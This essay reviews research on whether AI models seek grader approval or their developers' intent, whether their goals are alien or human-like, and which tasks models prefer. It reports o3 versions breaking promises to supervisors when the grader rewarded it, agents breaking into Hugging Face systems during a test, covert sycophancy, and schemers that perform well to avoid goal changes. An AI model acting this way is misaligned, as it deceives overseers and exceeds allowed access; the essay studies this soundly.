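If an agent is trained on a video game in which the coin is always at the right end of the level, moving the coin shows whether the agent learned to seek the coin or to run right. It is harder to tell whether a model's goal is to do the task or to get the grader's approval, because a model that seeks approval will also do the task properly whenever the grader rewards that. Training on more varied tasks doesn't help if the grader marks all of them correctly.

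*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that seeks its grader's reward from one that cares about what its developers want. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A model that cared about what its developers wanted would break the promise less often if it had learned that they preferred honesty.

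They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version of o3 mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during the training run across 14 programming evaluations, though by different amounts. These versions differ from the public o3, and the results do not show how much of the tendency safety training would remove.

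The experiment also can't show whether approval was a final goal or an instrumental one. A model might want approval for its own sake, or because approval makes its goals less likely to be changed. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The difference would matter once the grader no longer had power over the model, because a model that sought approval only instrumentally would then have no reason to continue.

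### The case for alien goals

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training will give powerful AIs thoroughly alien goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises the first step of their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* On this view, current training methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people care about food and love, and many who enjoy both choose to have no children.

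Some of these drives could look human. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature, which observers might call humane. But people who want to conserve nature might still remove parasites and disease-carrying mosquitoes if they could, and an AI that wanted to conserve humans might likewise edit us until it liked us better. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice. It may act nicely in training for several reasons that would no longer apply once it was more capable and had many more options.

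A model could behave well in training whether or not it has human values. This is a good reason not to treat good behaviour as proof of human values, but a weaker reason to expect alien ones. To conclude that the model's values are probably alien, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claim that training produces strange drives much more easily than human ones.

Pachocki describes AI as the product of repeating a simple optimisation step many times with an enormous amount of computing power. He argues that because this process is so unlike the one that produced human intelligence, we can't assume that AI follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a person would. He distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to achieve the goal it has been given, from value alignment, whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting.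 A model could do very well on tests of goal alignment and still fail at value alignment.

Pachocki sees weaknesses in both main methods developers use to instil good values. One method rewards a model for following written principles. It works well on average but depends on training that covers enough situations. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

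The other method draws on pretraining, for example by steering a model toward the well-behaved characters in human writing. Pachocki thinks that hard training on difficult objectives can undo the effect. A model that began with good-sounding thoughts may learn to change them to justify whatever achieves the objective. People do this too, as when a student who wants a high mark persuades himself that copying is collaboration.

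### Characters learned from people

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out the persona selection model, which, if correct, makes human-like goals more likely. In their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining because it has to predict what they would write. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", and users mostly interact with that character. Predicting what an AI assistant will do therefore depends largely on understanding the Assistant's traits.

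After researchers trained models to put security flaws into computer code, the models began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that this happens because training makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would do what it was trained to do, and someone who slips flaws into another person's program is probably malicious. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the wider malice does not appear, although the code is much the same. This is fairly strong evidence that models learn something about a character from their training tasks, as well as which outputs earn reward.

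Even a goal that looks alien may come from human writing. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about its secret goal, and the model completed it by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that any part of its training rewarded an interest in paperclips. But the paperclip-making machine is one of the best-known examples in human writing about dangerous AI, so paperclips are a natural way to finish the sentence. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that training on documents about misbehaving AIs made models misbehave more, according to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*

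Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the persona explains. At one extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system and has no goals of its own, so no other goal lies behind any love of mathematics the Assistant shows. At the other, the network is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. In that case, the Assistant might love mathematics while the network wants something else.

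Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without any persona, as it did in programs that reached superhuman play at chess and Go without learning from human games. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more post-training would give a network more opportunity to develop aims outside the persona. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not find their account less useful that year, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

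The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Pachocki in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, thinks Anthropic's training shapes a new character rather than merely selecting an existing one. He accepts that an Anthropic model recently used motivated reasoning in some serious failures, but doubts that training for character makes this more likely than training on rules does.

### Whether current models are alien

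Carlsmith doubts that current models are as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone rewards it for anything. By contrast, humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so they could not have been born wanting it. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks that having the concept so early makes the model's goals more likely to involve it.

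He also says that when models deceive people or resist being shut down, they mostly seem to be completing a task, protecting a value such as harmlessness, playing a recognisable character, or perhaps seeking power or survival for its own sake. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue for the sake of something truly strange. He complains that people count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that AI is hard to align, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

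The incident at Hugging Face took place after Carlsmith wrote, and it fits his description in one respect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the test's scorer worked. This aim is easy to recognise because students have a similar one when they ask a teacher what will be on the exam. But it is different from caring about the subject, and an aim that people recognise is not necessarily one that developers wanted.

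Some evidence suggests that models also choose goals differently from people. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a cognitive science task in which participants choose what to learn. People explored gradually and differed a good deal from one another. Most models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. This is a reason not to assume that a model familiar with human goals will choose among them as a human would, though one laboratory task doesn't show that the models have alien final goals.

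Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that models' motives would look very strange if we understood them, and that this strangeness will persist or grow in more powerful systems. He argues separately that strange motives could still be safe. His case that current language models have mostly recognisable aims seems stronger than the case that their aims are thoroughly alien. But his case relies heavily on behaviour that people have observed and understood, and truly alien aims would be the easiest to miss.

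### Which goals training would select

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offer a way to compare these possibilities. They argue that we should expect an AI to have motivations that lead to behaviour that causes training to select those same motivations. Unlike a wish to fail examinations, a wish for the grader's approval meets this condition, because it leads to high reward, which strengthens the wish.

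Mallen and Shlegeris include a possibility missing from the table of programming models. An AI with almost any long-term goal might do well in training so that nobody changes the goal before it can act on it. They call such an AI a schemer. Bostrom's pi machine could write excellent programs for this reason. They use "fitness-seeker" for an AI that wants reward, or whatever else gets it selected. An AI might also have a jumble of drives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

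Since all of these motivations can do equally well in training, selection alone doesn't determine which one a network ends up with. The outcome also depends on which ones the network is likely to start with or learn easily. A language model can already play human characters, so it can take on their motivations more easily.

A simplified calculation shows how the head start and the selection work together. Suppose four motivations begin with different shares of influence over a model's behaviour. The grader makes mistakes on a tenth of the tasks, and only the wish for approval leads the model to exploit them, so it earns an average reward of 1 while the other three earn 0.9. After each round of training, we multiply each share by its reward and rescale the shares so that they add up to 100%:

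| Motivation | At the start | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a conscientious programmer | 50% | 37% | 5% |
| Wanting working programs | 30% | 22% | 3% |
| Wanting tidy code | 15% | 11% | 1% |
| Wanting the grader's approval | 5% | 30% | 91% |

With a perfect grader, all four would earn 1 and the shares would never change. With these invented numbers, persona-based goals dominate after a little training and approval-seeking dominates after a lot. Marks et al. and Højmark et al. may therefore both be right, but about different amounts of training. Real training is much messier, and the o3 results fit this explanation but don't show that it is correct.

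According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, fitness-seekers try to do well only in ways that somebody can check. Their performance would therefore be uneven. A fitness-seeker working on mathematics would have good reason to produce proofs that the Lean software accepts, but it would care whether a theorem was interesting only to the extent that its graders could tell.

Supporters of the behavioral selection model acknowledge that it has gaps. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, says that it leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when the AI reflects on them. A commenter on the original post asked what happens if an AI keeps learning after its release, so that selection continues after training. Redwood Research warns that fitness-seeking could be unstable even without such learning. Copies of an AI that share notes while they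 work might move from wanting approval on the current task to pursuing a common long-term aim that none of them had at the start.

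## Which tasks current models prefer, and whether it affects how well they do them

Training gives a language model some tendencies that its developers intended and probably others that they didn't. One way to look for the unintended ones is to offer a model two tasks and see which it chooses. If models avoid some work that people value, their low scores on it might reflect effort as well as ability. A "preference" here is a tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

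### What models say and what they choose

A stated preference is one an agent reports, while a revealed preference is one observers infer from choices the agent has to carry out. The two often differ in humans. For example, someone may say in a survey that she would pay more for free-range eggs and then buy the cheapest ones.

Mazeika and colleagues collected models' stated preferences between outcomes as varied as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave every outcome a number called its utility. The further one outcome's utility is above another's, the more likely the model should be to choose it. If a single list of utilities fits nearly all of a model's choices, the choices are coherent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. On average, the utilities predicted about 94% of the choices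 that the researchers had held back from the fitting, so the answers are far from random. But choosing an outcome didn't bring it about, so the answers don't show whether a model would do anything to get it.

Describing a hypothetical choice vividly does not make a model's answer a revealed preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' general principles with their choices in specific situations. For example, it asked models whether sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and then told them that they controlled a trolley heading for five people. *AI Revealed Preferences* objects that the second question was still hypothetical, because the models had no reason to think they faced a real trolley. The objection seems right, although the comparison could still show that a model applies its principles unevenly.

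Models' choices in games also differ from their stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed more concerned about others and the environment when asked directly than when they played. In the games, they favoured their own payoff more strongly than their earlier answers predicted.

### Twenty models and a choice of work

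*AI Revealed Preferences* tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though stronger models have appeared since. In each trial, the model saw two options and had to write A or B on the first line, then start on the option it had chosen.

To turn thousands of choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score. They report the scores on the Elo scale familiar from chess. When option A comes first, the probability that the model chooses it is:

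1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score + *b*)/400))

Here *b* measures how much the model favours the option that comes first. Suppose A scores 200 points more than B. With no order bias, the model picks A 76% of the time. If *b* is 200, it picks A 91% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, which averages to about 70%. Ignoring the bias would make the preference look weaker than it is.

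Order bias was a serious problem for some models. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points, which means that when it liked two options equally, the odds were 257 to 1 that it would choose the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second option. The formula can correct for this bias, but when order decides almost every choice, few choices are left to show which task the model prefers. The most capable models had much smaller biases, so their scores are more trustworthy.

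### Tedium, leisure and paid work

The first experiment gave models a choice between a list of items and a list of the same kind twice as long. Some lists were tedious, such as temperatures to convert or words to put in alphabetical order. Others required a little creativity, such as writing crossword clues or making up joke meanings for acronyms (for example, "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA). For most tasks, the short lists had 5 to 80 items.

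A model might choose a short list just to write less, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that required the same amount of output. Most models still chose the short list more often when the task was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the weaker correlation could be chance in so small a group. The more capable reasoning models also chose the longer creative lists more often.

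The second experiment used 180 real questions, in nine categories, from Quora, a question-and-answer website. The researchers also asked models to write about anything they wanted, had Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that might have prompted the resulting essays, and added 20 of these as "leisure" questions. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine categories of human question, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while all 20 models tended to avoid recommending products and making ethical judgements. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, enough for a model to choose the top category over the bottom one 97% of the time.

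The word "leisure" may be misleading, because it suggests a rest from work. One invented question asks what is so special about fungi, and a person answering it on Quora would not obviously be taking time off. The result shows that models tend to choose questions whose answers resemble what they write when nobody gives them a topic. That could reflect a liking for those subjects or a tendency toward the text they produce most readily. The wording may also have influenced their choices, since a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others.

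A further analysis found that models favoured questions where a good answer could be very helpful, by 204 points, and avoided obscene ones by 463. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, by 310 points, which the researchers call "covert sycophancy". A model that can choose another question can avoid criticising a bad novel without having to praise it. This matters for performance that humans value, because honest criticism may help the novelist a lot. However, the models themselves judged which questions had these features, and their judgements agreed only moderately.

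The third experiment used GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI drew from 44 occupations to measure economically valuable work. Models chose between tasks from different sectors and began the one they preferred. To save money, the researchers stopped them after 300 tokens, or a couple of hundred words, but the models did not know this would happen when they chose. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, health care and manufacturing were near the middle, and real estate, retail, and finance and insurance scored below zero. People pay for all of this work, and pay well for some of the finance work, so the models were evidently not ranking it by its value to an employer. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for sectors, lower than the 0.79 for categories of question.

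Anthropic also measures task preferences and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report revealed preferences on five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. A forum post, *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, says that the evaluation in the Claude 4 card also let models opt out, and set the score for opting out at zero. A choice between two tasks can show that a model prefers accounting to real estate, but not whether it would rather do neither. With an opt-out at zero, a negative score means that the model usually prefers to decline the task. The cards cover only Anthropic's own models, so they can't show whether a preference is specific to Anthropic's training.

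### How well the choices fit together

Preference cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, were rarer in more capable models on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Order bias also complicates this result. A model that always picked the first option would show no preference between tasks, but if the order of each pair was random, a quarter of its triples would form cycles. Weaker models tend to have stronger order bias, so the drop in cycles might reflect less order bias rather than more coherent preferences. After the researchers left out the six most biased models, the correlation for the Quora questions was still fairly strong, at −0.60. For the GDPval tasks, it shrank to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

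The researchers prefer the results that include all the models, because choices that depend on order are incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair if we want to know how a model will choose, but less helpful if we want to know whether capable models have more definite likes and dislikes. For the second question, the evidence from paid work is weak. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which directly compared stated and revealed preferences, found only moderate coherence.

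### Whether training explains the preferences

*AI Revealed Preferences* describes many of these preferences as "emergent", meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Companies sell models partly to take over tedious work, so they have no reason to make models avoid it. Models prefer questions that invite essays about stillness over questions about broken computers, though nobody is likely to have rewarded such essays. Heavy training on code might explain why models like technical jobs, but it doesn't obviously explain why they dislike real estate.

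These are good reasons to think that nobody intended the preferences, but weaker reasons to think that training didn't produce them, since training has many effects that its designers did not want. The researchers suggest that models may avoid uncomfortable truths because they were trained on human approval. People give unwelcome answers lower ratings, and once developers discourage flattery, the model's remaining option is to avoid the question.

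Tedium aversion could have a similar source. A model that gets each temperature conversion right 99% of the time has a 45% chance of getting a list of 80 completely right, but only a 20% chance with a list of 160. If it was trained to earn reward for correct answers, it might learn to favour tasks it can finish without a mistake. Joke acronyms have no wrong answers, so doubling the list would matter less. This explanation doesn't assume that the model dislikes boring work, but it may be wrong, and the experiment was not designed to test it.

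Human writing is another likely source of this aversion, since it contains many complaints about repetitive work and relatively little praise for tasks like alphabetising. A model that learned to imitate people could also learn to avoid such work. Testing models before post-training would be one way to check this, but the researchers had no access to those versions.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) found in *Social Priors* that reading can change whom a model prefers to work for. They trained copies of a Qwen3 model on invented articles about why people use AI. Some copies read that users mostly want to help others, and some that users mostly want to exploit them. The models then had to choose between tasks that would benefit different people and complete the one they chose. The original model's preference for helping its user over a third party was 1.57 on the researchers' scale. It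 fell to 0.15, close to indifference, in the copies that read about exploitative users. The articles contained no reward for choosing one task over another. The pattern was less clear in a second model, but the result makes it risky to call a preference independent of training just because nobody rewarded it.

### Reported motivation and the quality of the work

A person who dislikes a task often does it badly. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for the same connection in five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,305 small tasks and asked each model to rate how motivated it was to do each one, from 0 to 100. The ratings were fairly stable when they asked twice. The models gave high ratings to coding tasks and low ratings to counting from one to a billion.

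The models did the tasks in separate sessions, and another language model marked the results. Motivation reported before a task had a correlation of 0.33 with overall quality, so it accounted for about 11% of the variation in the marks. The correlation rose to 0.41 when the models reported their motivation afterwards, possibly because they could see their own answers and reported less motivation when they had answered badly.

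The correlation doesn't show that motivation improved the work. The tasks included some that no model could finish, such as counting to a billion, and some that models are trained to refuse. A model will tend to give such tasks a low rating and then get a low mark, even if it puts equal effort into every task. If a score is ability multiplied by effort, the whole correlation could come from ability. Nahum and colleagues' own results give some reason to suspect this. When they asked models to break down their motivation, the two underlying factors were roughly how interesting and valuable the task was and how able the model rated itself. Both rose and fell with overall motivation.

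Experiments that keep the task the same are more informative. Nahum and colleagues added a short message before each task. One offered $1,000 for success, others appealed to guilt or a sense of purpose, and two tried to discourage the model, one of them by saying that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard. The encouraging messages reliably raised reported motivation, but their effects on quality were mixed and differed from model to model. The discouraging messages reliably made the answers shorter and worse.

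This damage is real, but it may have nothing to do with motivation. Telling a model there is no point in trying hard is close to telling it not to try hard, and models learn to follow instructions. A decent actor would give a duller reading if told the same thing, without having lost interest in acting.

Nahum and colleagues also made models choose between tasks, and the models tended to choose the one for which they had separately reported more motivation. The researchers stopped each model after it chose, just before it started work. As in the GDPval experiment, the models had reason to expect that they would do the task, so this is reasonable evidence that their reports match their choices. It does not show that they work harder on the tasks they choose.

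### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman tested more directly whether preferences affect effort. They worked out which outcomes each of their seven models preferred, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality rather than another, or saving giant pandas. They then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that its work would be entered in a competition, and that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if it won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

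Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promises, and they saw every pair in both orders to remove order bias. If the models cared about the outcomes in a way that affected their work, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. The researchers used the same judges to check whether other changes to the prompt made a difference:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | Clear improvements, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
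|---|---|---|
| Urging the model to do its best | 76.8% | 25 |
| Calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |
| Offering a preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 |

The models produced better work when asked for more effort, which shows that they could improve and that the judges could detect it. Offering the models what they preferred made no detectable difference, even when the gap between the two outcomes was larger or the models could reason before writing essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

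The judges could have been rewarding length, because the models wrote more when the prompt urged them on. Reports on technical failures grew by about 66 words. This is a reason for caution about how much better the work was. Length does little to explain why preferred outcomes failed to improve the work, since they barely changed the length or the other measured features of the writing.

A model might also have doubted, as most people would, that any sponsor would save a thousand lives because of an essay. But the models did respond to some consequences. When the prize would fund something harmful, their work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman had deliberately chosen harms that developers probably train models to avoid, and they removed outright refusals before judging. The poorer work may therefore be a milder form of refusal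 that models learned in training, which could happen even if they don't generally work harder for things they value.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, a prompt that directly concerns effort changes the models' work, while an attractive reward has little or no reliable effect. The models' effort seems to depend more on what kind of performance the prompt calls for. They may not decide how hard to try by weighing what a point is worth to them, as the simple model of a score assumed.

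Neither study quite shows whether a model does worse at a task because it dislikes the task itself. Zhou and Ackerman varied the prize but not the work, and Nahum and colleagues compared tasks that also differed in difficulty. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, came closer. According to Zhou and Ackerman, it found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So the tedium results give us reason to expect models to avoid alphabetising when they have a choice, but little reason to expect them to do it badly when they don't.

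### The model or the character

A language model usually answers as a helpful assistant, but it can take on other personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked whether a model's preferences change with its persona and whether anything underlying them stays the same. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, then looked for a pattern in each network's internal activity that would predict how much it favoured a task.

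The researchers found a pattern in each model that predicted its choices well, even on topics left out of the search. In Gemma, they moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99% by strengthening the pattern on one task and weakening it on the other. This is better evidence than a model's own report because it shows something inside the network that affects what the model chooses.

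Next they told Gemma to act as an evil character. Its preferences then had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15). But the pattern they had found in the assistant still predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. The pattern was stronger on harmless tasks for the assistant and on harmful ones for the evil character. This suggests that Gemma may represent preference in a similar way for both characters, even though they prefer different tasks.

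On this evidence, a model's preferences depend heavily on the character it is playing, although different characters share some of the machinery behind their preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underneath every persona. Such a set would have been some support for the idea, which Marks and colleagues discuss, of an alien mind behind the personas. But failing to find it with one method in two fairly small models does not rule it out. The results were also weaker for the larger model, Qwen. The researchers could not control its choices in the same way, and the pattern did not carry over between the normal assistant and a version trained to be a sadist.

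The preferences in the experiment with 20 models therefore belong, at least in the first place, to the assistant character that each company has trained. If a user asks a model to play a bored estate agent, it might show quite different preferences.

### How alien the preferences are

Most of the preferences researchers have found in models would be ordinary in a person. Many people dislike copying out lists, enjoy explaining ideas and avoid telling friends that their novels are bad. When models had free time and a computer, they chose pastimes that human programmers have enjoyed for decades. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw Mandelbrot sets, which are intricate mathematical patterns, and to run Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of growing and dying cells. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

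Language models' reports of how motivated they are to do different tasks somewhat resemble what people expect of humans. This is weak evidence that the models have human motives, because they learned from human writing. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to rate 15 tasks each, from a set of 60. Some rated how motivated a typical human would be to do each task, and the others rated how motivated a typical AI system would be. The models' own reports had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings for humans. People expected humans to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and language models not to be, but the models reported high motivation. A language model can't do this work, so its answer probably reflects how people write about animal shelters more than what the model would do.

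*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, notes that the models' rankings were mostly sensible, with elephants above cockroaches and more lives above fewer. But the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far more than Christians. Few people would openly rank lives like this, but caring about nationality and religion is very human, and a mind with truly alien values might not sort people into these groups at all.

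The models also resemble each other more than a group of people probably would. Twenty models wrote 400 essays on subjects of their choice, and the model that labelled the essays classified 84% as "contemplative". Memory was the most common theme. Twenty people would surely have written more about everyday subjects such as football. These comparisons are inexact because *AI Revealed Preferences* did not give humans the same choices.

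So far, what current models prefer is less alien than how their preferences connect to behaviour. Some models reverse a preference when two options change places, which is odd by human standards, though people show milder versions of the same bias and the strongest models have it much less. It is odder that a model can rank outcomes consistently and then work no harder to get the ones it ranks highest. People also praise causes they never support, but they have other wants that move them to act. Zhou and Ackerman found no such wants among the outcomes they tested, but they did not test the most capable models.

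## What a score reveals about ability and about goals

Psychologists who test animals have learned to be careful about treating scores as plain measures of ability, because an animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to that ability. Language models may call for similar care, even though offering them outcomes they prefer seems to make little difference to how well they work.

### Elephants and sticks

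A chimpanzee that sees a banana out of reach may fetch a stick or a box and get it, with no sign of trial and error. Elephants seem clever in many other ways, but they had done badly at problems like this. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) describe in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* how they put fruit beyond the bars of an enclosure at the National Zoo in Washington and gave three elephants bamboo sticks. The elephants scratched themselves with the sticks, hit the walls with them and prised at the doors, but never used them to reach for the fruit.

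The researchers then hung fruit overhead in the yard and supplied sticks, along with objects that an elephant could stand on. In his seventh session, a seven-year-old male called Kandula rolled a plastic cube under the fruit, put his front feet on it and pulled the branch down. The next day he used the cube nine times and also rolled it to the edge of the yard to reach blossom on a tree. When the researchers hid the cube, he found it. When they replaced it with a tractor tyre, he usually rolled the tyre into place.

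Foerder and colleagues think the sticks were the problem. An elephant uses the tip of its trunk to find food by smell and touch. To hold a stick, it has to curl the tip backwards, so it can't smell or feel what it is reaching for. People might also fail to think of using a stick if they had to shut their eyes to hold one.

This result comes from one elephant. Over 28 sessions, two adult females never used the sticks or a tub that they could have stood on, and they may have lacked the ability, the interest or Kandula's experience of playing with the cube. Still, one clear success can show that an ability exists, and a long run of failures may mean only that nothing has brought it out.

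Some successes are misleading too. In the 1900s a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, but he was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) cite him as a warning to people who test AI. They also describe dogs that seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects. The experimenters had moved the reward in a container, and the dogs were following the container.

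### Fair tests for machines

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what a system knows or is capable of, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines usually neglect this distinction. He notes that a small child would almost certainly score low on one well-known scale of how "brain-like" a system's behaviour is, despite having a human brain.

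Firestone sets out three conditions that can make a comparison fairer. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network call a cat a dog. This doesn't necessarily mean the network sees nothing the way we do, because it works from the exact numbers in the file, while a person looks at a screen with human eyes. When researchers made the changes strong enough to fool networks that viewed the picture through a model of the retina, people who saw it briefly also mistook the cat for a dog.

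Researchers can also do the reverse and test people under the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label patterns of noise as a "crossword puzzle", which seems less strange given that they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from similar labels agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

Sometimes a fair comparison needs different materials for each species. Psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money, because money would not motivate a rat. When people recognise objects from small patches of a picture, their accuracy collapses once the patches shrink past a critical size. Neural networks show the same collapse on patches chosen to suit networks. In one study that tested networks on patches chosen to suit humans, their accuracy declined gradually, which looked like a fundamental difference from people.

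Fairer tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may be unable to pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar. Similarly, nine image networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone argues that this failure probably reflects a deep difference, because none of his three conditions seems to explain it.

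An examiner needs to know a lot about a mind to meet these conditions. Foerder and colleagues could redesign their test because they knew what elephants do with their trunks. Someone testing an alien mind might not know whether it had anything equivalent to a trunk, or what that would be.

### Anthropocentric bias

Examiners can easily miss the peculiarities of language models. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of sums with large numbers. A model receives text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. A sum such as 100100100 + 999999 may therefore be split awkwardly, and models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

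In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the ability it tests. They point out that researchers who study humans worry about both undeserved success and undeserved failure, while those who study language models worry almost entirely about undeserved success.

One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Humans had beaten language models at making the verb agree with a distant subject. But the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback, whereas the models had received no such preparation. When another researcher, Lampinen, included a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better, even on more deeply nested sentences.

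A model may also get a hard problem wrong when it answers immediately, but get it right after writing out its reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf also describe small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but kept giving wrong answers because memorised answers interfered with it. Researchers found the method by looking inside the networks.

Elicitation is the attempt to get a system to perform as well as it can. Examiners may give it better instructions, worked examples, tools or more computing time. They can never be certain that they have found its best performance, because another prompt might raise the score. Too much help can also cue the system to the answer, as happened with Clever Hans. A system could also do badly on purpose if a low score served its goals.

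People can disagree about whether a difficulty is an obstacle or part of the task. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human scores on puzzles that involve changing one string of letters in the same way as another. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without a programming tool, and that the lower scores were therefore not evidence about their grasp of analogies.

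Millière and Rathkopf would examine whether the failure comes from the same parts of the model that produce its successes. That could show why the model failed, but it wouldn't settle which ability the examiner should care about, since a model might be able to spot analogies without being able to cope with an unfamiliar alphabet unaided.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a method because humans don't use it. A model with a general method of adding would be competent at addition, however strange the method. Memorising millions of sums would not be enough, because the model would fail on any new sum. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, since these are the ones we know, but they deny that a mind must match human abilities to have its own.

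### One behaviour and many goals

Suppose that elicitation has gone well and a system scores 90% on a set of programming tasks and 40% on a set of proofs. Many explanations fit these scores, the most obvious being that the system wants to do well at both and is worse at proofs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

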